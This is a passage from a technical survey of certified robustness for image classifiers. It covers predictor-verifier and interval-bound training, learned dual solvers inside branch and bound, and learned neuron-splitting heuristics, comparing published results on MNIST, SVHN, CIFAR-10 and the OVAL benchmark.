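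| | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

Predictor-verifier training gave the lowest verified error on all three datasets. Dvijotham and colleagues knew of no earlier result with a verified error below 100% on CIFAR-10.

Joint training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures slightly on MNIST but substantially on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 the certifiable classifier got more than half of the unaltered pictures wrong, about twice as many as the ordinary one. Adversarial training kept more accuracy, and on SVHN it also had a much lower error under PGD attack, 23.63% against 33.14%. However, its true worst-case error on SVHN could be anywhere between 23.63% and 100%. On CIFAR-10 the two methods did about equally well under attack, but only because the network was small. A much larger adversarially trained network had an error of 12.7%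 on unaltered pictures and 54.2% under PGD, though it still had no useful upper bound on its worst-case error.

Predictor-verifier training matched Wong and Kolter's MNIST result in 6 minutes, whereas Wong and Kolter needed five hours on a somewhat slower GPU. Dvijotham and colleagues estimated the speed-up at roughly 25-fold after adjusting for the difference in hardware. They reached their own best result in 20 minutes.

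The resulting classifiers were also quick to verify. On MNIST, 15 milliseconds of computation per test picture gave nearly the best possible verified error. Dvijotham and colleagues could not get a useful bound for convolutional networks trained adversarially. They switched to smaller, fully connected networks with a penalty on large weights, but the bounds were still weaker than those for the jointly trained classifiers at every time limit.

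### How much the learned multipliers added

The constant verifier, which outputs zero for every multiplier, makes it possible to separate the effect of learning the dual variables from the effect of training on a bound. For this comparison all classifiers trained on the bound alone ($\kappa = 1$), and the verified error comes straight from the verifier's output, with no further optimisation:

| Dataset | Verifier | Error on unaltered pictures | Error under PGD | Verified error |
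|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Constant | 1.29% | 3.08% | 5.00% |
| | Direct | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| | Backward-forward | 1.28% | 3.07% | 4.72% |
| SVHN | Constant | 24.80% | 38.03% | 45.92% |
| | Direct | 22.50% | 35.98% | 42.93% |
| | Backward-forward | 16.59% | 33.14% | 41.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant | 60.12% | 69.32% | 72.21% |
| | Direct | 59.38% | 67.68% | 70.79% |
| | Backward-forward | 58.89% | 68.05% | 71.36% |

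Both trained verifiers beat the constant one on every dataset. The better of the two lowered verified error by 0.56 percentage points on MNIST, 4.40 on SVHN and 1.42 on CIFAR-10. The backward-forward design beat the direct one only on SVHN. Dvijotham and colleagues report one figure per setting and don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the MNIST gain, 56 images out of 10,000, may be partly due to chance.

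Learned multipliers can tighten the bound for a given classifier, and they can also lead training to a better classifier. The PGD error helps separate these effects because it does not depend on the multipliers used at test time. It fell by 4.89 points on SVHN, slightly more than the verified error did, and by 1.64 points on CIFAR-10. The gap between PGD error and verified error therefore did not shrink on either dataset, so the gain seems to have come from better classifiers. Dvijotham and colleagues do not report a direct check, which would compute the bound for one finished classifier with the multipliers set to zero and again with the learned multipliers.

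Some of the success in the first table did not need learned multipliers. On MNIST, the constant verifier's 5.00% beats Wong and Kolter's 5.82%, which accounts for more than half of the lead over their result. On CIFAR-10, zeros in place of learned multipliers were enough for a useful bound. The constant verifier's 72.21% is lower than the main result of 73.33% because the main result's classifier was trained with $\kappa = 0.5$, which traded some certified robustness for better ordinary accuracy.

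On SVHN, the backward-forward classifier has the same ordinary and PGD errors in both tables, so it is presumably the same network. Its verified error is 41.52% using the verifier's output directly, slightly worse than Wong and Kolter's 40.67%. Further optimisation at test time lowers it to 37.56%, so the optimiser contributed almost as much as learning did. On MNIST, the verified error is the same with and without this optimisation, so the verifier's initial output was good enough.

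### Dropping the verifier network

Five months later, Gowal and colleagues showed that using zeros could give much better results. They trained on interval bounds, as the constant verifier does, and focused on the loss and the training schedule. Five of the eight researchers had also worked on the verifier networks.

As in Wong and Kolter's loss, worst-case values replace the classifier's scores, but here they come from intervals. The right class gets its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. With $z$ for the ordinary scores, $\hat z$ for these worst-case scores and $\ell$ for the cross-entropy, the loss is

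$$L = \kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1 - \kappa)\, \ell(\hat z, y).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the weight on ordinary accuracy, the reverse of its role in predictor-verifier training. It falls slowly from 1 to ½ while $\epsilon$ rises slowly from zero. The final training $\epsilon$ can be larger than the test $\epsilon$, which Gowal and colleagues found made robustness carry over better to new images.

| | MNIST, predictor-verifier | MNIST, intervals | CIFAR-10, predictor-verifier | CIFAR-10, intervals |
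|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
| Error on unaltered pictures | 1.20% | 1.06% | 51.36% | 47.91% |
| Error under PGD | 2.87% | 2.11% | 67.28% | 64.53% |
| Verified error | 4.44% | 2.23% | 73.33% | 72.91% |

The comparison between zeros and learned multipliers is not fair, because Gowal and colleagues also used larger classifiers and an exact solver that could run for ten minutes on each image. Neither paper combines a trained verifier with the new loss, schedule and network sizes, so it is unknown whether learned multipliers would still have helped. But all these changes together cut the verified error of interval training on MNIST from 5.00% to 2.23%, about five times the improvement from learning the multipliers.

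At $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, interval training reached a verified error of 8.05%, compared with the previous best of 19.32%. On the smallest MNIST classifier, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven attack steps, and two minutes for a later, faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. These results left little reason to design and train a second network.

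### Why looser bounds train better classifiers

It is strange that intervals should work so well, because they are the loosest of the common relaxations. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, studied this systematically. They first measured tightness on an ordinary MNIST classifier, as the area under the curve of the share of pictures certified at each $\epsilon$. Then they trained a small convolutional network with each relaxation and certified it with the same relaxation at $\epsilon = 0.3$:

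| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only for undecided ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN with interval limits | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

If one relaxation certifies every picture that a looser one certifies, whatever the classifier's weights, then a perfect optimiser would certify at least as many pictures with the tighter relaxation, because it could always use the looser one's best weights. hBox is provably tighter than intervals in this sense, but it still did worse. The problem must therefore lie in how gradient descent searches for the weights.

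Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties. One is discontinuity, which can occur with a single neuron. Let the margin be $\text{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and a trainable weight $w$ near zero. The true smallest margin is 1. When $w$ is just below zero, CROWN uses a lower line of slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 1. When $w$ is just above zero, it uses slope 1, which gives a bound of $w$. At $w = 0.01$, decreasing $w$ to just below zero would raise the bound from 0.01 to 1, but the gradient points towards increasing $w$. Just below zero, the gradient is zero, which gives no indication that a small increase in $w$ could cut the bound from 1 to almost 0. Interval bounds give 1 on both sides.

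The other property is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. Imagine shifting the first layer's weights by an amount $\delta$ in a fixed direction. The interval bound is then piecewise linear in $\delta$. CROWN's upper line has the slope $u/(u-l)$, in which both limits depend on $\delta$, and each later layer adds and multiplies such fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can be as high as

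$$2 \cdot 3^{B} M^{B+1},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer and $B$ is one less than the number of ReLU layers. For two ReLU layers and 100 neurons per layer, this is 60,000. It is only an upper limit, but functions of this kind can have many poor local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

The best evidence for the role of discontinuity comes from an experiment that loosened the intervals before each ReLU. One version widened every interval by 1 at both ends. Others widened it by an amount that never exceeded 1 but jumped as the interval's limits changed, so their intervals were tighter. With few jumps, 81.8% of MNIST images were certified after training, compared with 80.0% for the constant widening. With a thousand times as many jumps, the average over four runs was only 57.0%, and the results varied widely.

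Discontinuity and sensitivity do not fully explain the results. CROWN with interval limits has both properties, yet it certified 70.5% on a fully connected MNIST network, while hBox, which is only discontinuous, certified 57.0%. On one FashionMNIST network, CROWN with interval limits beat intervals by 41.1% to 40.4%. Repairing a relaxation is also difficult. Fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 for every undecided neuron removes the jump in the example but creates another where a neuron becomes permanently off. Using slope 1 there as well removes the new jump but makes the bound much looser. Both variants trained worse classifiers than CROWN did, and no variant that Jovanović and colleagues tried beat intervals.

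A trained verifier's bound should be easier to optimise than CROWN's, because the dual objective is continuous in the classifier's weights and uses interval limits without the fraction $u/(u-l)$. If the verifier is built from affine and ReLU layers, the multipliers are piecewise linear in $\delta$ and the bound is piecewise quadratic. This follows from the formulas, though Jovanović and colleagues did not test learned duals. An easier bound to optimise would fit the 2018 results, in which learned multipliers did slightly better than intervals while most tighter relaxations did worse.

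### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight relaxation and changed the optimisation. Instead of the loss at the current weights $\theta$, they minimise its average over randomly perturbed weights:

$$\bar L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(\theta + \sigma\,\xi)\big].$$

Here $\xi$ holds one independent standard normal random number per weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbations. The average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss jumps. In the one-neuron example with $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged bound at $w = 0.01$ has a slope of about −3.4 instead of +1, so an optimiser would move back towards the better side. Too small a $\sigma$ leaves the bad local optima in place, and too large a $\sigma$ flattens the good ones.

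Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues tried two approximations. PGPE adds and subtracts random perturbations and compares the losses. It computes no gradients, so it works even for relaxations that cannot be differentiated, but it is very slow. RGS averages the gradients at a few perturbed points and is up to 40 times faster. Its theoretical flaw is that no individual gradient contains information about a jump. In the example, every sampled slope is 0 or 1, so their average still points the wrong way.

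On a small MNIST network at $\epsilon = 0.1$, intervals did better than CROWN when training used ordinary gradients, certifying 91.23% compared with 90.04%, but CROWN did better with PGPE, certifying 91.53% compared with 87.02%. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, intervals with ordinary gradients still certified the most, at 25.72% compared with 22.19% for CROWN with PGPE.

RGS worked well in practice despite its flaw. On a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million weights, at $\epsilon = 2/255$, CROWN with RGS certified 59.34%, while the interval-based method that Balauca and colleagues tuned for the same network certified 56.36%. But interval-based methods certify more than 63% with the standard seven-layer network, which has about 17 million weights. Training that network with CROWN takes too much computation, with or without smoothing. Training with tighter bounds can therefore produce a better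 classifier of the same size, but so far larger classifiers trained with looser bounds do better.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The leading methods now use something even less strict than intervals during training. One of them, MTL-IBP, mixes the interval loss with the loss on an attacked picture:

$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}}.$$

Another, SABR, propagates intervals from a small box around an attacked picture instead of the full box. Neither loss is a valid upper bound, so robustness has to be proved after training, usually by branch and bound. For the original MTL-IBP classifier at $\epsilon = 2/255$ on CIFAR-10, quick incomplete verification certified 51.35% of pictures, while complete verification certified 63.24%.

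Until recently, researchers tuned each method by hand, which made comparisons unreliable. CTBench, a benchmark published in 2025, put the main methods into one library and searched systematically for good settings. Most of the methods performed better than their inventors had reported.

The main new idea in 2026 was to learn from an adversarially trained teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) presents CC-Dist, which trains a certifiable classifier to match the teacher's activations just before the output layer. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised ordinary accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and the certified share from 63.51% to 64.43%, averaged over six runs. The teachers are very hard to certify. One classified 88.23% of test images correctly, but branch and bound certified only 1.2% of the first 500.

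*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which instead trains the classifier to match its output probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the original. It also uses an interval loss with the ordinary class label to make the classifier certifiable. In both methods, the teacher provides targets for the classifier, not for any dual variables.

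Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned older methods with an automated search over 300 settings per method and benchmark. They looked for the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy instead of a single best figure. Each table entry gives the error on unaltered pictures, followed by the verified error. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories.

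| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, CTBench tuning | 32.51%, 44.01% | 51.49%, 64.72% | 73.23%, 80.18% |
| Intervals, 2026 tuning | 30.82%, 44.01% | 49.02%, 64.65% | 67.88%, 78.40% |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench tuning | 21.18%, 35.59% | 45.72%, 64.59% | 64.03%, 72.27% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 tuning | 20.13%, 35.46% | 45.82%, 64.73% | 60.25%, 69.33% |
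| CC-Dist | 18.45%, 35.40% | 44.87%, 64.48% | 56.22%, 72.12% |
| AD-CERT | 20.79%, 34.92% | 46.31%, 64.16% | 59.94%, 71.81% |
| SortNet | 32.28%, 43.06% | 45.16%, 59.61% | 74.31%, 81.82% |

SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, is designed so that its scores cannot change faster than the input. This design works very well at 8/255 and poorly in the other two settings.

The newer methods are much better than plain interval training for small changes, but at 8/255 they have hardly any advantage in verified error. There, plain interval training, which is the constant verifier of 2018 with better training and a larger network, comes within half a percentage point of the best ReLU result. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to that size as insignificant because results varied by about as much between training runs. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, their interval-trained classifier has a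 verified error of 6.00%, and AD-CERT's has 6.02%.

Many of these figures are probably optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate validation images, the trade-offs were almost always worse.

None of the methods that Melis and colleagues or Kaulen and colleagues compare uses a trained verifier. Melis and colleagues describe interval bound propagation as the core of all recent leading methods. These methods deliberately loosen their training loss, so they don't need a network that predicts tighter bounds during training. But verification after training is still slow. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the MTL-IBP classifiers at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 208 hours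 with a limit of 100 seconds.

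## Learning the update steps inside branch and bound

Branch and bound spends most of its time computing bounds, and a single hard property can need thousands of them. These bounding problems are similar because they all involve the same classifier with different neurons fixed as on or off. Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021), in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, trained a network to exploit this similarity. Their network improves the multipliers over many small steps and replaces only the rule that sets a solver's direction at each step, whereas the verifier of Dvijotham and colleagues predicts all the multipliers in one pass.

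Jaeckle and colleagues argue that general-purpose solvers fail to use information that verification problems have in common. These problems share the same kinds of variables and constraints, and their coefficients come from trained weights, which are far from random. A learned rule could exploit regularities that nobody has built into a solver. They thought there was plenty of room for improvement because earlier learned verifiers had outperformed only a weak baseline, interval bounds, by a small margin. They also trained a separate network to choose which neuron to split, but the bounding network works with any splitting rule.

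### One step of the bounding network

The bounding network is a graph neural network, a kind of network that passes numbers along the edges of a graph. Here the graph is the classifier itself. Each hidden neuron is a node, and the edges carry the classifier's own weights. The method uses Lagrangian decomposition, in which each hidden neuron has one multiplier $\rho$. As before, the signs here are reversed to give upper bounds on the violation. One step goes as follows:

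1. Solve the decomposition's small problems at the current multipliers. This gives the current bound and two values for each neuron's input: $z^A$, which comes from the layer before, and $z^B$, which comes from the neuron's own triangle.
2. Describe each neuron by four numbers, $(\rho,\; z^A,\; z^B,\; z^B - z^A)$.
3. Turn these four numbers into a list of 32 numbers, the neuron's embedding, using a small two-layer network.
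4. Update the embeddings layer by layer, once forwards through the classifier and once backwards.
5. Reduce each embedding to a single number $\delta$ with a linear layer, and move the multipliers: $\rho^{t+1} = \rho^t - \eta^t \delta^t$.

The forward pass combines three things for neuron $j$ of layer $k$. Writing $e$ for the embeddings and leaving out the bias,

$$e_k[j] \;\leftarrow\; \text{ReLU}\Big(A_1\, e_k[j] \;+\; A_2\, \big(W_k e_{k-1}\big)[j] \;+\; A_3\, \bar e_{k-1}[j]\Big).$$

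The first term is the neuron's own embedding. The second is the previous layer's embeddings, weighted by the classifier's weights $W_k$. The third, $\bar e_{k-1}[j]$, is the plain average over the neurons that feed into neuron $j$. The backward pass has the same form but uses the next layer and transposed weights. After both passes, each neuron's direction can depend on the state of every other neuron. In an ordinary subgradient step, each multiplier's update depends only on its own disagreement, $z^B - z^A$.

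The doubling example, $y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x)$, shows what a better direction could achieve. At the multipliers (−0.8, 0.5), the two neurons have the features

$$(-0.8,\, -1,\, 1,\, 2) \quad \text{and} \quad (0.5,\, -2,\, 0,\, 2).$$

Both disagreements are 2, so a subgradient step moves both multipliers by the same amount, although the second is already at its best value. The direction (1, 0) with a step size of 0.2 would reach the best multipliers, (−1, 0.5), in one step. The other three features differ between the two neurons, so a trained network could in principle output a different direction for each.

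The matrices $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ are the same for every neuron and every layer, so the number of learned weights does not depend on the size of the classifier. The settings that Jaeckle and colleagues used give about 7,400 weights, whereas a fully connected verifier that predicts every multiplier directly can need tens of millions. Because the weights are shared, the trained network can also run on a classifier it has never processed.

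Jaeckle and colleagues write that the step size shrinks over time, but their formula, $\eta^t = \eta^0 \sqrt{t}$, makes it grow. They probably meant to divide by $\sqrt{t}$. By step 100, the formula as written makes the step size ten times larger instead of ten times smaller.

### Reproducing supergradient ascent

With suitable weights, the bounding network takes exactly the steps of supergradient ascent (subgradient descent with the signs reversed). *Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Jaeckle, 2022) proves this with only two numbers per embedding. A neuron's disagreement, $d = z^B - z^A$, is the fourth feature.

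The first layer computes $d$ and $-d$ and applies a ReLU, which gives $\max(0, d)$ and $\max(0, -d)$. Setting $A_1$ to the identity matrix and the other matrices to zero makes both passes leave these numbers alone, since neither is negative. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first:

$$\max(0, d) - \max(0, -d) = d.$$

For example, when $d = -3$, the embedding is (0, 3) and the output is −3. The embedding needs two numbers because a single ReLU would set every negative disagreement to zero.

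The best possible bounding network is therefore at least as good as plain supergradient ascent with the same number of steps and the same step sizes. A trained network may be worse, because training may not find good weights. The proof also doesn't cover the solver in the experiments, which used Adam. Adam adjusts each step using running averages of past gradients, but the network's four features include no information about past steps. *DOGE-Train* (2022), a related method for integer programming, has an optional recurrent connection that summarises earlier updates.

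### A loss with a reference level

Training lowers the bound over a whole run of $K$ steps, because that is how branch and bound uses the network. For training problem $i$, with $g_i$ for the bound, the loss is

$$L_i = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{K} \gamma^t\, g_i(\rho^t) & \text{if } g_i(\rho^K) > g_i^{\text{solver}} - \kappa, \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A small value rewards fast progress in the first few steps, and a value near 1 gives more weight to the final bound. Jaeckle and colleagues used 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, so the weight falls from 0.99 at the first step to 0.37 at the last.

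The number $g_i^{\text{solver}}$ is the bound that supergradient ascent reaches on the same problem, and $\kappa$ is a small positive allowance. Once the network's final bound beats the solver's by $\kappa$, the problem's loss is zero, so it no longer affects training. This prevents a few problems with very low bounds from dominating the total loss. This could happen in branch and bound because the bound on a subproblem with contradictory splits can fall without limit, and without a cut-off the network could keep lowering its loss there forever.

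The solver therefore provides a reference value for the bound, but its multipliers do not appear in the loss, so the network isn't penalised for reaching an equally good bound with different ones. By the definition used here, this is training without solver labels, although the solver must still be run on each training problem to get the reference value. A cut-off at zero might have avoided these runs, because branch and bound discards a subproblem as soon as its bound is below zero, but Jaeckle and colleagues do not report trying one. They chose the solver's value because the network runs for 100 steps and their solver for 500, so they expected equally good bounds to be enough for faster verification.

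### Regenerating the training problems

The bounding network should train on the kind of subproblem it will solve, but those subproblems depend on the network. Its bounds determine which parts of the search are finished and which need another split. Each new subproblem also starts from its parent's multipliers, which the network produced. *Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with a pair of networks, where one has to learn from multipliers that the other outputs and whose distribution is generally unknown before training.

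Jaeckle and colleagues dealt with this by collecting data in three rounds. They used 100 properties of one small classifier, all of which a verifier based on linear programming could prove in under 800 seconds. In the first round, they ran branch and bound on these properties with supergradient ascent, recorded every subproblem's neuron limits and its parent's multipliers, and trained a first version of the network. In the second, they ran branch and bound again, using the trained network to compute the bounds, added the new subproblems to the data, and continued training. They repeated this in the third round with the improved network.

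Each round of training made 50 passes through 10,000 subproblems. The researchers drew the same number from each property and took them from different stages of the search, since subproblems near the end have many more fixed neurons than those near the start. Collecting the data and training the network took 72 hours in total.

### Falling back on the solver

A learned rule is not guaranteed to converge, and on a few subproblems the network's bound may get worse. The bound is still valid, but branch and bound would have to split further. Jaeckle and colleagues therefore compare each subproblem's final bound with its parent's. If it has not improved by at least 0.05 on the smallest classifier, or 0.1 on the two larger ones, they switch to supergradient ascent.

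The solver then also handles any subproblems split from that one, since the network would probably do badly on them too. A failure wastes the time spent running the network but loses no progress, because the parent's bound remains valid for each of its parts. The reported results therefore reflect the network and the solver together. Jaeckle and colleagues do not report how often the solver had to take over.

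### The OVAL benchmark

The experiments used three CIFAR-10 classifiers, Base, Wide and Deep, the same ones other researchers used to compare the solvers described earlier. Base has two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer, with 3,172 ReLUs. Wide has the same layers but more channels, giving it 6,244 ReLUs. Deep has two extra convolutional layers and 6,756 ReLUs. All three were trained with Wong and Kolter's robust training method.

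Lu and Kumar introduced the OVAL benchmark in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019). Each property pairs one correctly classified picture with one randomly chosen wrong class. Benchmarks with a fixed $\epsilon$ contain many properties that every verifier proves immediately, and others that an attack refutes immediately. To avoid both, Lu and Kumar chose $\epsilon$ separately for each property. They used binary search to find the largest value at which branch and bound with linear programming could prove robustness within a time limit of one hour for Base and two hours for the larger networks. They also included a few properties that had timed out but were probably true.

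The benchmark has 1,666 properties for Base, 300 for Wide and 250 for Deep. Nearly all of them are true, so it measures how quickly a verifier finds proofs and barely tests how quickly it finds counterexamples. It also makes the linear programming baseline look slow, because that baseline's time limit set the difficulty of the properties. This does not obviously favour the bounding network over supergradient ascent.

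### Results with the bounding network alone

Jaeckle and colleagues compared the bounding network with supergradient ascent, using the same rule for splitting neurons and the same type of computing setup, one GPU and four CPUs. Each property had a limit of one hour:

| Classifier | Bounding method | Average time | Subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Supergradient ascent | 277.22 s | 8,654 | 4.50% |
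| | Bounding network | 219.62 s | 6,427 | 2.94% |
| Wide | Supergradient ascent | 624.36 s | 8,886 | 12.87% |
| | Bounding network | 513.63 s | 5,274 | 10.23% |
| Deep | Supergradient ascent | 241.80 s | 3,314 | 4.00% |
| | Bounding network | 214.55 s | 2,784 | 2.80% |

The bounding network cut the average time by 21% on Base and, without further training, by 18% on Wide and 11% on Deep. This is good evidence that the learned rule does not depend on one set of weights, but all three classifiers have similar layers and share a dataset and training method. Jaeckle and colleagues expect the approach to extend to sigmoid and other activations, and describe how, but their experiments cover only ReLU networks.

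About 92% of the time saved on Base came from hard properties, those that had taken the linear programming verifier more than 2,400 seconds. These make up a quarter of the set, and the network had trained only on easy properties. The average time fell from 872.54 to 665.64 seconds on hard properties, from 82.66 to 78.85 on medium ones, and from 57.49 to 46.70 on easy ones.

The gain on a typical property is much smaller than the gain in average time. The median time fell from 71 to 64 seconds on Base, from 95 to 92 on Wide, and from 63 to 55 on Deep. The averages depend heavily on timeouts, each counted as 3,600 seconds. On Base, timeouts contribute about 162 of the average 277 seconds for supergradient ascent and 106 of the 220 for the bounding network.

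It is also unclear how evenly the two methods used the GPU in the comparison. According to the main text, the bounding network processed 200 subproblems at once, while supergradient ascent processed as many as fitted in memory, up to 1,600 on Base. But an appendix gives 300 for both methods.

### Comparison with better-tuned solvers

Supergradient ascent ran for 500 steps per subproblem in these experiments. Jaeckle and colleagues chose that number on validation data, but De Palma and colleagues ran the same kind of solver for only 160 steps and got faster results. The two papers share a smaller set of about 100 properties per classifier, which comes from the 2020 verification competition. Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on it too. All the methods below used the same basic splitting rule. Each entry gives the average time and the share of timeouts:

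| Bounding method | Reported by | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supergradient ascent, 500 steps | Jaeckle and colleagues | 922 s, 21% | 744 s, 13% | 349 s, 5% |
| Bounding network, 100 steps | Jaeckle and colleagues | 758 s, 17% | 600 s, 10% | 285 s, 4% |
| Supergradient ascent, 160 steps | De Palma and colleagues | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Proximal method, 100 steps | De Palma and colleagues | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
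| β-CROWN | Wang and colleagues | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6 s, 0% |

With 160 steps, supergradient ascent was about as fast as the bounding network on Base and faster on the other two classifiers. The implementations and probably the hardware differed, so small differences in this table mean little. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the bounding network's advantage came from a baseline that took too many steps. A fair test would run both methods on the same machine, with the number of steps tuned to minimize total verification time.

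The speed gap between β-CROWN and the bounding network is too large for such differences to explain easily. β-CROWN was more than three times as fast on Base, five times as fast on Wide, and more than 40 times as fast on Deep. It also needs no training. Both methods use the triangle relaxation, so the gap must come mostly from how quickly each gets good bounds and how it computes the neurons' limits.

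A bounding network could in principle learn to set β-CROWN's slopes and multipliers, if its last layer kept them within their allowed ranges. But Jaeckle and Kumar's group used β-CROWN without such a network in the 2021 competition. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), their entry computed bounds with β-CROWN and with a solver for a tighter relaxation. Five years later, tuning these settings for each input is still the standard approach. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes α-CROWN as the leading bound propagation method with adjustable relaxations, and the alternative it proposes also tunes its settings by gradient descent.

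### How many properties repay the training

Jaeckle and colleagues acknowledge the one-time cost of training and argue that frequent use makes up for it. Their figures make it possible to estimate how frequent that use would have to be. The 72 hours of preparation are 259,200 seconds, and on Base the bounding network saves 277.22 − 219.62 = 57.60 seconds per property:

$$\frac{259{,}200}{57.60} = 4{,}500 \text{ properties}.$$

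| Classifier | Time saved per property | Properties needed to repay 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.60 s | 4,500 |
| Wide | 110.73 s | 2,341 |
| Deep | 27.25 s | 9,512 |

Each property concerns a single wrong class, so the 4,500 properties come from 500 images with nine wrong classes each. The same network works for all three classifiers, so they share its training time. Running the full benchmark once would save about 38 hours, a little over half of the preparation time.

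The number of properties that must be verified before the savings offset the training depends strongly on how hard the properties are. On Base, it would take about 1,250 hard properties, 24,000 easy ones or 68,000 medium ones. In ordinary use, with one $\epsilon$ for a whole test set, many properties would be easier than any in OVAL, and the saving per property could be close to zero.

The calculation counts every hour equally, although training and verification may use different hardware. It leaves out the time spent choosing settings, running any unsuccessful training, and retraining the network for a classifier so different that it no longer transfers. All of these would affect the number of properties needed.

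Some omissions make the bounding network look worse than it is. A property that times out counts as one hour, however long the solver would have needed. On Base, the bounding network settled about 26 more properties than supergradient ascent, and someone who needs those proofs may value each at more than an hour of computation.

The break-even point depends most on which solver the bounding network is compared with. Compared with 160-step supergradient ascent, the network saves about 18 seconds per property on the smaller Base set, which raises the break-even point to roughly 14,000 properties. It saves no time over supergradient ascent on Wide or Deep, and none over β-CROWN on any of the three, so in those cases the training time is never recovered.

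## Heuristics learned for branching and how they compare with dual training

Branch and bound also runs faster if the verifier chooses better neurons to split. Splitting a poorly chosen neuron leaves two problems about as hard as the original, when a better choice might have made both easy to prove. Researchers have trained networks to make this choice, but the training signal differs from the one for bounds. A bound has a gradient with respect to the multipliers, which can be used to improve them. The choice of neuron is discrete, and its full effect on running time is known only when the search ends. Learned branching therefore relies on imitating expert decisions or on trial and error.

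### Strong branching and the improvement score

The expert rule is usually strong branching, which comes from integer programming. It tentatively splits the problem on each candidate, bounds both halves, and chooses the candidate that improves the bounds most. This keeps the search small but makes every decision very slow.

Lu and Kumar, in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph network to imitate strong branching at a fraction of the computation. They rate each candidate by an improvement score. Reversing their signs to get upper bounds on the violation, let $g > 0$ be the bound before the split, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the bounds on the two halves. The score is

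$$m = 1 - \frac{\max(g_1, 0) + \max(g_2, 0)}{2g}.$$

The score is 0 if the split leaves both bounds at $g$ and 1 if it proves both halves. Pushing a half's bound far below zero does not raise the score further, because a bound just below zero is already a proof.

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate splitting with a two-neuron network small enough to score by hand. Its inputs are $x_1 \in [-1, 1]$ and $x_2 \in [0, 1]$, its neurons are $a = \text{ReLU}(2x_1)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and its output is $y = b - a$. Suppose we want to verify that $y \le ⅙$. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of ⅔ on $y$, so the bound on the violation is $g = ⅔ - ⅙ = ½$.

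Splitting $b$ gives an upper bound of 0 on $y$ in both halves, which proves the claim, so the score is 1. Splitting $a$ proves only one half. When $a$ is off, $x_1$ is at most zero, so $b$ is off as well and $y$ is 0. When $a$ is on, the relaxation still allows $y = ½$, which makes the bound on the violation ⅓ and the score $1 - ⅓ = ⅔$.

The order reverses if the property to verify is that $y$ stays above −½. Splitting $a$ then scores ½ and splitting $b$ scores 0. So the best neuron to split depends on the property as well as the classifier, and a fixed ranking of neurons would not be enough.

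### The price of a solver label

A typical subproblem for the Base classifier has about 1,300 undetermined neurons. Lu and Kumar tried only about 140 per label. Some were neurons that a quick hand-designed rule rated highly, and the rest were picked at random to cover every layer. One label still took about 200 seconds, because each candidate requires solving two linear programs. At that rate, trying all 1,300 would take about half an hour for a single split.

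They also ran strong branching from start to finish, labelling every split, on only a quarter of the properties that did not time out. For the others, they used a quick rule for up to ten splits, labelled the next one, and repeated this until they had about 20 labels or the search ended. This gave 17,958 training examples and 5,923 validation examples from different stages of the search.

At 200 seconds each, these labels would take more than 1,300 hours on one CPU. Jaeckle and colleagues report generating them in less than 24 hours on ten CPUs, which is under 240 CPU-hours. Many labels must therefore have taken much less than 200 seconds, perhaps because subproblems late in a search have fewer undetermined neurons. Training the network took about six more hours.

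### Learning a ranking

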